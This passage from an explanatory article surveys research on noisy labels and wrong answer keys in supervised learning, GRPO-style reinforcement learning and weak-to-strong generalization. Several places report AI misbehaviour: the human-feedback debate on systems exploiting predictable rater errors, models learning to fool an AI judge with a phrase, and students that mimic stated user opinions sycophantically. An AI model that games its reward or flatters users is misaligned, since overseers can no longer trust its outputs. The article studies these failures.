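- when the label is "legitimate": (0.8 × L(legit) − 0.1 × L(spam)) / 0.7

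A spam message gets the first penalty 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. On average, the L(legit) terms cancel (−0.16 and +0.16), leaving exactly L(spam). The same holds for legitimate messages. The corrected loss is "unbiased", meaning that over many examples it matches the loss that correct labels would have given, even though nobody has identified any wrong labels.

Dividing by 0.7 magnifies chance fluctuations in the data. The divisor is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so if both rates were 45%, it would be 0.1 and the fluctuations would count ten times as much. Individual penalties can also become negative. Patrini and colleagues tested a version of this correction for many categories, and forward correction worked better. Researchers have since used the same arithmetic to correct noisy rewards in reinforcement learning.

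Both methods need the error rates, and the labels alone don't reveal them. A spam rate of 0.73 in the labels could just as well come from perfect labelers and messages that are spam 73% of the time. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that, in general, many combinations of error rates and true rates produce the same labels, so recovering both requires a further assumption.

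Patrini and colleagues assume that each category has some perfect examples, such as a message that is unmistakably spam. They train a network on the uncorrected labels and find the message that it most confidently predicts labelers will call spam. If the network gives "spam" 80% and "legitimate" 20% for that message, those figures become the first row of the matrix. The weakness is that the whole row depends on the network's estimate for one example. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues instead use a group of examples with confident predictions and count their labels, which lets them bound the error for a given amount of data. But they still assume that mistakes depend only on the true category, which is false if an annotator mislabels poodles but no other dogs.

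### Ignoring labels that don't fit

Other methods use the order in which networks learn instead of error rates. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, gave random labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Early in training, the network predicted the true category of many mislabeled photographs, but it later memorized their wrong labels. In *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021), a network trained with 20% of its labels wrong had memorized almost all of the wrong ones by its fiftieth pass through the data.

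The reason is how strongly each example pulls on the network. Suppose 80% of the labels on pictures of cats are right, and the network gives "cat" a probability of p. Each correct label pulls p up with a force of 1 − p, and each wrong one pulls it down with a force of p. At first p is small and the correct labels dominate. At p = 0.8 the two sides balance, because 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8. From then on, features that the cat pictures share can't improve the fit, so the network can improve it only by using quirks of individual pictures, such as a smudge in the background, to reproduce each wrong label. Liu and colleagues proved that both phases occur even in a simple linear model, given enough input features.

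Early stopping ends training before the second phase, typically when accuracy on held-out examples stops rising. Liu and colleagues let training continue but add a term to the loss that keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones.

Co-teaching filters the examples instead. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks side by side:

1. Each network computes its loss on every example in a batch.
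2. It selects the examples with the smallest losses, because a label that fits what the network has learned so far is more likely to be right.
3. It passes these to the other network, which trains on them.
4. Over the first ten passes through the data, the share of examples that each network discards rises from zero to the estimated share of wrong labels.

The exchange is there because a network that chose its own examples would keep confirming its own mistakes. Two networks with different starting points make somewhat different ones. Han and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST:

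| Mistakes in the training labels | Ordinary training | Forward correction | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all digits | 94.1% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| 50%, spread over all digits | 66.1% | 79.6% | 91.3% |
| 45%, always the same wrong digit | 56.5% | 0.2% | 87.6% |

The right label was the most common one in every row, so the low scores for ordinary training come from memorization. Han and colleagues trained for 200 passes and reported the average of the last ten, whereas Drory and colleagues stopped early and found little damage until the wrong label reached nearly 50%.

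Forward correction's 0.2% accuracy is far worse than guessing. The method had to estimate its matrix from the noisy labels, and with a split of 55% to 45% it probably treated each digit's usual replacement as the correct label. Its correction would then have turned right answers into wrong ones.

None of this helps with the poodles. If every poodle has the label "cat", the network learns this rule early, without memorizing anything. Drory and colleagues used early stopping throughout and still lost the full 20% to the mislabeled clusters. Co-teaching could even make things worse. Once both networks have learned that poodles are cats, a rare poodle with the correct label has a large loss, and they throw it out.

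### Errors that the labels cannot reveal

Suppose some people write the digit 1 with such a long upstroke that it resembles a 7, and labelers mark 70% of these figures as "7" and 30% as "1". The labelers are wrong 70% of the time if the writers meant 1, but only 30% of the time if they meant 7. In both cases the images are the same, and the probability of a particular sequence of n labels, k of them "7", is 0.7^k × 0.3^(n−k). No algorithm can therefore use this data to tell the two cases apart, however large the network or the training set.

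If developers knew that labelers misread these figures 70% of the time, they could still apply the same correction as before, even though most of the labels are wrong. The rate of "1" labels would be 0.7 if none of the figures were ones and 0.3 if all of them were. The observed rate is 0.3, so developers could conclude that all of the figures are ones.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) considers K categories where the most common label may be wrong on a share ε of the examples. In the worst case, any method that learns only from the noisy labels has an error rate at least ε(K − 1)/K above the best possible. For a yes-or-no question with ε at 10%, that is 5 percentage points, the same as guessing on the affected 10%, and more data doesn't reduce it. Zhu and colleagues also proved that training as if the labels were correct comes close to the best guarantee any method can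 offer. Trained this way, a simple classifier built on image features that another network had learned without labels matched or beat the best published results on a set of photographs that people had mislabeled.

The labels alone support more than one answer equally well, so choosing between them requires other information. According to *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), when the error rates were unknown, earlier methods relied on clean labels, repeated labels for the same example, or further assumptions.

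Clean labels are the most direct check. Asking a few of the writers which digit they meant settles the question. But the check has to include the odd-looking figures, and if those make up 1% of the data, a random audit of 100 images has a 37% chance of missing them all. In many tasks there is also no writer to ask, so the "clean" label is only a reference label with mistakes of its own.

Repeated labels help less than they seem to. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that three independent labels per example are the minimum needed to work out the error rates. For a yes-or-no question, there are three unknowns: the true rate of "yes" and the labelers' error rate in each direction. Two interchangeable labelers provide only two facts, how often one of them answers "yes" and how often both do. A third labeler adds a third fact, how often all three answer "yes", but the equations then have two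 mirror-image solutions, one with labelers who are mostly right and one with labelers who are mostly wrong. Choosing between them requires assuming that labelers are mostly right, which is false for the misread digits. Extra labelers help with that choice only if they don't share the misreading, for example because they grew up with that style of handwriting.

Assumptions about the errors can also make it possible to recover the correct labels, but a false assumption gives a confident wrong answer. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume that similar-looking examples have similar error rates, because people tend to confuse them in the same way. This assumption is reasonable for blurry pictures. But if labelers call poodles cats and get nearly all other dogs right, a method that applies the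 same low error rate to poodles will classify them as cats.

### Sending disagreements to a reviewer

Confident learning, a method from Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, flags labels that may be wrong and leaves the final decision to people. A model trains on part of the data and predicts the labels of the rest, so its predictions never cover examples it trained on. For each category, the threshold is the model's average confidence in that category across the examples labeled with it. If an example is labeled "dog" but the model's confidence in "cat" exceeds the threshold for cats, the method flags the label.

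Northcutt and colleagues applied this method to the test sets of ten widely used benchmarks and asked crowd workers to check the flagged labels. The workers confirmed that about half were wrong. That is a good rate for reviewers, since only a few percent of all the labels were wrong, but automatically overwriting every flagged label would have replaced many correct ones. The method also misses any mistake that the model shares with the labelers, such as calling poodles cats.

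A language model has learned from other text, so it may label a text correctly even when the label it is given is wrong. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, used language models to correct emotion labels for tweets and other short texts. They prompted the model with several labeled examples, including the text they wanted to check and its existing label, and asked it to label that text. The model could copy the existing label from the prompt. When it gave a different one, they treated the original label as a probable error and replaced it with the model's.

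Six colleagues of the team, all male student researchers in their twenties, judged the results. Their views on which labels were unreasonable matched those of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, significantly better than chance, and they tended to prefer these models' replacement labels. Their agreement with two other models was not significantly better than chance.

The team also trained a small classifier on the tweets, using either the original or the corrected labels. On a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.689 with the original labels and 0.692 when the language model had corrected both the training and test labels. When only the training labels were corrected, the score fell to 0.680. The original test labels may have been wrong, which would make this last score too low. Or the classifier may have learned the language model's labeling habits and scored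 well only when the same model had corrected the test labels. These scores can't distinguish between the two explanations, and there is often no single correct label for an emotion.

### The dispute over human feedback

The digits experiment became evidence in an argument about whether human ratings can safely train powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that human raters make errors that follow simple, predictable patterns. The best prediction of their ratings therefore includes the errors, and a system that maximizes ratings will seek out cases where people wrongly approve. He expects this to be fatal if the system is powerful enough.

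One participant in a later online debate asked how this fits with the digit experiment, suggesting that if a network can learn from 20 noisy labels for every correct one, biased ratings might make an AI system slightly worse but not deadly. A critic answered that the experiment never made a particular wrong digit a more common label than the right one. When the two were equally common, accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to about 50%, by the critic's reading of the graph. Yudkowsky's worry concerns cases where raters usually give the wrong answer, and the same results suggest that a network would learn the wrong answer in those cases.

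The other side replied, fairly, that mislabeling ones as sevens 40% of the time is also a simple, predictable error. If such errors were dangerous in themselves, accuracy should have declined steadily as the bias grew, but it hardly moved. The critic thought accuracy held up because it counts only the network's top answer, and that the network had probably learned the bias but showed it only in its second choice. The probabilities that Drory and colleagues measured support this explanation. Still, the critic thought the experiment should barely change anyone's mind in either direction.

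The critic is right about what the experiment tested, but this doesn't establish how often human raters are mostly wrong. Raters can be mostly wrong in close cases without being wrong overall. Suppose a correct answer deserves a score 0.5 higher than an incorrect one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, unbiased raters would prefer the correct answer 62% of the time. If the incorrect answer is longer and raters give it an extra 0.8 for length, they would prefer the correct one only 43% of the time. The same raters could still choose correctly in most comparisons, where the difference in quality is larger or the lengths are similar. A reward model trained on their choices would learn their preference for length, which would decide the close cases.

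Rare mistakes can also matter more when training a chatbot on ratings than when training a model to read digits. The test digits were a random sample, so a blind spot covering 1% of them could lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot trains on its own answers, so if raters wrongly approve of a rare kind of answer, training can make it common.

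## Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys

In supervised learning, a mislabeled image of a digit trains the network towards the wrong digit every time the image comes up. In reinforcement learning, a wrong answer key only determines which of the model's own attempts earn a reward, so the harm depends on which mistakes the model already makes.

When the grader is a program, developers call the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". DeepSeek made it popular with R1, which it trained with GRPO, and most open reasoning models now use it.

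### Eight answers to one question

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. Six reach the right answer, two make the same mistake, and the answer key contains that mistake too. The checker gives the six right answers a reward of 0 and the two wrong ones a reward of 1.

The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. GRPO therefore gives these advantages:

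- for each wrong answer, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- for each right answer, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The model could already produce the right answer, and training on the wrong key makes it less likely to do so. With a correct key, the right answers would have had an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. The wrong key reverses the sign of every advantage in the group.

Training reinforces rarer mistakes more strongly. If only one of the eight attempts had matched the key, its advantage would have been +2.65. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong key "active" if the model sometimes produces its answer and "inactive" if it never does. An inactive key wastes the attempts, because every advantage is zero, while an active key trains the model to make the mistake. A model that makes the key's mistake 1% of the time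 will still make it at least once in about 8% of groups of eight attempts.

### Wrong keys and faulty checkers

A checker can also misgrade an attempt when the key is right, as in the rope problem. A false negative is a right answer that gets no reward, and a false positive is a wrong answer that gets one, such as a faulty program that passes a weak set of tests.

Different checkers tend to make different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these mistakes. Rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of right ones, and on general science questions they reject 42% to 65%. An AI judge tested on mathematics problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

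A wrong answer key makes every right answer a false negative and every answer that matches the key a false positive. These errors recur each time the question comes up, and a better checker won't prevent them.

### When noise reverses learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether checker errors only slow learning down or can make a model worse. Their answer depends on one number, known as Youden's index:

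J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is the chance that a right answer earns a reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and a coin flip has a J of 0. If J is negative, wrong answers earn rewards more often than right ones.

Rad and colleagues show that, on average, a right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the probability that an attempt is wrong and η is the learning rate, p changes at a rate of

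−η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Everything here except J is positive as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, p only drifts. If J is negative, p rises until the model is always wrong.

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, J is 0.7. When half the attempts are right, the advantage gap is 0.7/0.497, or about 1.41, compared with 2 for a perfect checker, so the model learns about 70% as fast. According to the analysis, it still reaches the same accuracy in the end.

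To test this, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family to write Python code, and corrupted its rewards by different amounts. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. Noise with a positive J should only slow learning, but real training runs end before the slower models catch up. With J at 0.3, the model finished at 14.6% to 16.0% accuracy, against 20.8% with clean rewards. At the same J, false positives reduced accuracy more than false negatives did.

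The analysis also assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right, so it doesn't cover errors that a model can learn to trigger, for example by adding a phrase that leads an AI judge to accept a wrong answer.

For a single question with a wrong key, the false-negative rate is 100%, so J equals minus the false-positive rate. In the eight-answer example, both wrong attempts match the key, so J is −1. If the key is inactive, J is 0. A wrong key can therefore never improve the model's answer to that question. Any improvement has to come from other questions with correct keys, which can help because all the questions train the same network.

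### Correcting the rewards

Many developers also penalize a model for drifting too far from its starting point. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that under this penalty, noisy rewards lead to lower final accuracy as well as slower learning. They tried to undo the damage with the same kind of correction that researchers had used for noisy labels in supervised learning:

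corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

For the checker above, a reward of 1 becomes about 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes about −0.14, so the average reward is exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this correction just as it cancelled Redbird's bonus. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either used a variant that skips the division or divided by an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation.

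The method needs the two error rates. The team estimated them by running a reward model on 20% of the training questions, using answers already known to be right or wrong, and assumed that the same two rates applied to every question. The accuracy gains on grade-school mathematics and programming varied:

| Model in training | Reward model | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
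| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM (mathematics) | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM (mathematics) | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM (mathematics) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 8.6% | 8.7% |

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) applied the same formula to agents that operate a desktop computer. An AI judge decided from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed its task. Correcting for the judge's error rates raised the agents' success rate by an average of 5.1 percentage points compared with using the raw verdicts.

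It is less clear why the correction helps. In the variant without the division, using one pair of error rates for all questions amounts to multiplying every advantage by 1/J. That gives the rewards more weight relative to the penalty for drifting, but it can't turn a negative advantage into a positive one. The extra weight may be why one Llama model scored 71.0% when trained on rewards that were artificially corrupted and then corrected, compared with 65.7% on clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, which helps the model generalize.

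In the eight-answer example, the two wrong answers would still score higher than the others after this correction. The correction adjusts for the checker's known error rate but contains no information about which keys are wrong.

### How many wrong keys are too many?

Some experiments suggest that training can work despite very noisy rewards. In one by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on the MATH-500 mathematics problems after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards.

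Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. The average score stayed within one point of the result without reversals when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points. Reversing 10% of individual attempts did more harm than reversing 10% of whole groups.

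Plesner and colleagues explain the tolerance by noting that reversing all the rewards in a group reverses its advantages, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one. At 30% noise, it is 40% of its correct size and still has the correct sign. But they drew the noise afresh each time a question came up, so a question that got reversed rewards on one pass would probably get correct ones on the next. A wrong answer key stays wrong on every pass, and they note that their experiments don't model a checker with lasting blind spots.

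In the most surprising result, which used lasting errors, Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a Qwen model trained entirely on answers marked incorrect came within 5 percentage points of one trained on correct answers. The answers marked incorrect were the model's own attempts at the training problems. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them and found that eight were right. Some had been marked wrong because the original key listed only one of several valid answers, and others because the checker did not recognize the right answer in a different form.

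Zhu and Kang then re-checked the whole set. They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then compared these with the supposedly wrong answers, first using a program and then an AI judge. They also inspected samples by hand and found no errors by the judge in the last sample of 100. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems. This was a smaller share than the first 20 examples had suggested, but it meant that the original "100% wrong" training set had contained about 2,500 right answers.

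With those gone, the model trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. It also earned 149% more reward during training than the model trained on correct answers, because the wrong answers were mistakes it already tended to make. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

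With 50% of the answer keys wrong, none of five improved training algorithms consistently outperformed plain GRPO. One of them was a reward correction like the one above, and it failed even when given the true error rates. Human mistakes in the answer keys also reduced accuracy. When the team trained five models on the database questions, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points higher with hand-corrected answers than with the original ones.

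"Destructive" is still a strong word for the smaller doses. With 10% of the keys wrong, the average loss in mathematics was 1.5 points.

Gupta and Joshi think one side mostly studied random reversals, while the other mostly studied wrong answers that follow the model's own errors. That explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct keys with each model's most common wrong answer, which should be close to the worst case. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the keys wrong. With 50% wrong, Qwen got worse on puzzles about graphs and grids, and Meta's Llama models got worse in mathematics and science. If the checker had rejected some right answers, as in Shao's data, the real share of wrong keys would have been lower, but that wouldn't explain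 why Qwen and Llama differ.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models learned beforehand. Qwen's developers had trained it heavily on mathematics. When the team trained a small Llama model on more mathematical text and then to imitate worked solutions, it also improved even though 70% of the answer keys were wrong. Test questions that leaked into Qwen's training data may also have inflated its scores. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, one Qwen model reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

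A well-prepared model resists wrong keys, probably in part because right answers have more in common than wrong ones. The same algebra solves thousands of problems, while a slip on one problem may have little to do with a slip on another. This favors correct answers even when most labels are wrong, as it did with the digits. If the wrong keys followed a rule, such as always ignoring air resistance, a model could learn the rule and apply it to new questions. These experiments used scattered mistakes, so they don't test that case.

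### Letting the majority overrule the key

In the eight-answer example, the model's most common answer was right and the key was wrong. Yang and colleagues use cases like this in a method called Online Label Refinement. They noticed that early in training, models improve about equally on questions with wrong and right keys, because skills carry over. Later, models fall behind on the questions with wrong keys, so the method tries to fix those keys before then.

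After a few passes through the data, the model's majority answer replaces the key if it meets two conditions:

1. The share of attempts that give the majority answer has been rising, by more than about 5 percentage points per pass.
2. The current majority answer is also the one that has most often been in the majority so far.

Suppose that over five passes, the right answer appeared in 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6 of the eight attempts. The best-fitting line through these shares rises by 6.25 percentage points per pass, so the right answer replaces the bad key. Each right attempt's advantage then changes from −0.58 to +0.58.

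Yang and colleagues tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks before training:

| Wrong keys | Inactive, plain GRPO | Inactive, with refinement | Active, plain GRPO | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

When half the keys were wrong and active, over 90% of the majority answers the method selected were right. When 90% of the keys were wrong and active, plain training left the model worse than when it started, and refinement only brought it back to about its starting point. The active keys came from the model's current attempts, so the wrong key for a question could change during training. A published key that repeats the same mistake might be harder to overcome.

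Methods from supervised learning transferred badly. Keeping only the examples with the smallest losses, which works well for mislabeled images, cut the score from 35.5% to 18.1% when half the keys were wrong and active. In GRPO, a small loss often means that all the attempts got the same reward, so the method selects questions from which the model learns nothing.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose five of eight attempts share a wrong answer and three are right. If the majority answer serves as the key, each wrong attempt gets an advantage of +0.77 and each right one gets −1.29. The next group may contain six wrong answers, and the one after that seven. A growing wrong majority like this meets both of Yang and colleagues' conditions, and could even replace a correct key. Their proof that right answers emerge assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong answer in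 the key.

The danger is greatest when the model has no answer key and is rewarded only for matching its majority answer, the one it gives most often to a problem. This often works at first, even when most majority answers are wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. When a model can't solve a problem, its wrong answers tend to be scattered, so few of them match the majority answer and most correctly get no reward.

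Training removes this protection by making the answers more alike. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the rewards kept rising. Rahman and colleagues saw a Qwen model improve on science questions and then collapse after 500 steps, as it converged on a single output and its answers always matched.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, traced the collapse to questions on which the majority answer was wrong. Training stayed stable when they left those questions out. In practice, nobody can identify those questions without buying correct labels, so the team asked which labels are most worth buying.

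They measure a label's value by how much it would change the advantages. They take the difference between each attempt's advantage under the correct label and under the majority answer, then calculate the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If five attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other three are right, the value is 5.66, the highest possible for eight attempts. If the other three are also wrong, the value is 2.83, because the correct label would stop the model from learning the wrong answer but give it no right attempt to learn from. If the majority is right, the value is zero.

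Computing this value requires the correct label, so the team's method, CARE, predicts the value instead. It uses two small classifiers that take as input the model's internal activations, the lengths of its attempts and the distribution of its answers. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, and CARE keeps the majority answers that score highest. The second estimates which of the remaining labels would change the advantages most. CARE obtains those labels and drops the other questions from training.

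With correct labels for 20% of the questions, the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Model | Majority answers only | 20% bought at random | 20% bought with CARE | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Labeling a random 20% of questions barely helped, because wrong majority answers on the other 80% still caused a collapse. Dropping doubtful questions was important to CARE's success. Even a version that chose the most valuable labels with perfect foresight did worse when it kept training on all the other majority answers, reaching 39.5% with the largest model. For the smallest model, CARE matched full labeling with 40% of the labels.

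The labels that Wang and colleagues obtained were the dataset's own answer keys. If a key contained the same mistake as the majority answer, obtaining it would not change any of the advantages, and the first classifier would learn to trust similar majorities.

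## GPT-4 trained on the labels of a weaker model

Most of the wrong answer keys described so far contained scattered mistakes. A labeler that lacks ability makes more systematic ones, because it keeps failing on the same kinds of question. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker labeler, a model about as capable as the 2019 model GPT-2. GPT-4 became more accurate than its training labels, an effect the team called weak-to-strong generalization. The small model stood in for humans, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

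### Closing part of the gap

The experiment had four steps:

1. The team trained a small model on half of a dataset, using the correct labels.
2. The small model labeled the other half. Its answers are the "weak labels".
3. The team trained a larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well the student could have done.

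They repeated this for many pairs of models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used millions of times more computing power in pretraining than the smallest. The models did three kinds of task. The first was answering yes-or-no questions, which the team made from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modeling for ChatGPT, using human comparisons of responses.

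Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak labeler's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak labeler's accuracy)

In a side experiment on photographs, the weak labeler was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. A student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, and the same model trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. The PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42. A second, less capable student reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct labels, so its PGR was higher, at 0.58.

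With plain fine-tuning, which just trains the student to match the weak labels, nearly all students did better than their labelers, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Typical PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak labelers, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest labelers, sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
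| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

A positive PGR doesn't prove that the weak labels taught the student anything, because PGR measures improvement over the labeler's accuracy, not over the student's own accuracy before training. In chess, some large students trained by very weak labelers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

The poor result for reward modeling is the most worrying, since this is where human labels shape a chatbot's behavior. The "correct" labels are also least reliable here. They were human choices between responses, so a PGR of 100% would mean matching a model trained on those choices, including any preference they show for long or flattering answers. The experiment can therefore show that a student has learned to avoid a small model's mistakes, but not that it would avoid human labelers' mistakes.

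### How much the students copied

If a weak labeler is right 70% of the time, a student that always answers correctly will agree with it on 70% of questions, and a perfect imitator will agree on 100%. Burns and colleagues found that after plain fine-tuning, students' agreement with their labelers was often noticeably higher than the labelers' accuracy, so these students had learned some of the labelers' mistakes along with the task.

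Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes, even though they had more capacity to fit them. The team suggests that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when data is limited.

Longer training led to more copying. When the student was much larger than the labeler, its accuracy at reward modeling often rose and then fell, well before it had seen all the training examples once. Unlike the networks that memorized mislabeled photographs over many passes, these students were seeing each example for the first time, so they must have been learning the labeler's general habits. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points for reward modeling and 15 points for the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

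The copying also hid some of what the students had learned. On a subset of the language tasks, the team used correct labels to train a simple classifier on a model's internal activations. The classifier was 72% accurate on activations from the original pretrained model and 78% accurate on those from a student already fine-tuned on weak labels, noticeably better than the student's own answers. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the right answer easier to read from the student's activations, even where the student answered incorrectly.

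To test how much the type of mistake matters, Burns and colleagues built artificial labelers for a set of science questions. Each labeler was a simple classifier that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. Students trained on these labels were barely more accurate than the labels themselves. When the team replaced the mistakes with the same number of random ones, students became much more accurate than their labels. When the team instead added random mistakes to one artificial labeler's labels, the student reached roughly that labeler's original accuracy, because it filtered out the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones.

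In an even simpler test, the team added a sentence to every language question, stating the weak labeler's answer as the user's opinion and asking what the model thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The labels were as accurate as before, but the student could now get a near-perfect training score by repeating the opinion in the question, as a sycophantic chatbot does.

Burns and colleagues point out a major difference between their experiment and the problem they care about. GPT-4 had little reason to learn how a small model errs, whereas models pretrained on human writing have had a lot of practice at predicting people.

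### Rewarding confidence

Burns and colleagues also tried to make the student copy less, by adding a term to the loss that rewards it for keeping its own answer. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability that the student gives to "yes" and q the target probability. The ordinary cross-entropy loss is

CE(p, q) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and it is smallest when p = q. In plain fine-tuning the target is the weak label, w. The new loss has a second target, h, which is the student's current answer rounded to 1 or 0:

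L = (1 − α) × CE(p, w) + α × CE(p, h)

The weight α determines how much the student's own answer counts. Because CE(p, q) is linear in q, the two terms combine into one:

L = CE(p, (1 − α)w + αh)

The loss therefore pulls the student towards a blend of the weak label and its own rounded answer.

Suppose the weak label gives answer A a probability of 0.4, the student gives it 0.9, and the two terms have equal weight. The student's 0.9 rounds to 1, so the target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. The student becomes less confident but keeps A. Without the extra term, training would pull that probability down to 0.4 and the student would switch to the other answer.

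With α at 0.5 or more, the target for A is at least 0.5 whenever the student's answer rounds to A, even if the weak label gives A a probability of zero. Burns and colleagues set α to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They raised it from zero over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels had the most influence at the start, when the student was still learning the task. They also set the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch rounded to 1, or "yes". This keeps the student from drifting towards "yes" on everything, but it relies on knowing that half the true answers are "yes".

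Now suppose that A is false. The weak label leaned toward the right answer, and plain fine-tuning would have corrected the student. The extra term raises the target to 0.7 and preserves the student's mistake, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the confident answer is true.

The confidence loss therefore helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its labeler. If they disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions and the student is right on 70, keeping its own answers gives 70 correct and copying the labeler gives 30. If the student is right on 30, the numbers are reversed.

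The results fit this account. With the smallest labeler and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. With smaller students, which had less of an advantage over their labelers, the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. When copying the labeler was trivial, the loss raised the average PGR only to 4.6%.

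Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the loss differently in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, replacing the usual one with the reverse KL divergence. The usual loss heavily penalizes a student for ruling out an answer that the labeler considers possible, while the reverse KL divergence puts more weight on confident predictions. The new loss worked better in most of their tests. Other methods, such as the one in *Trust Functions* (2026), train the student on the weak labels that are predicted to be correct.

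### Why students outdo their labels

A student can improve on its labels when it is unable to fit the mistakes in them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this precise for tasks where the answer is a number. They call the student's remaining error on the weak labels the "misfit", and proved that

student's error ≤ labeler's error − misfit

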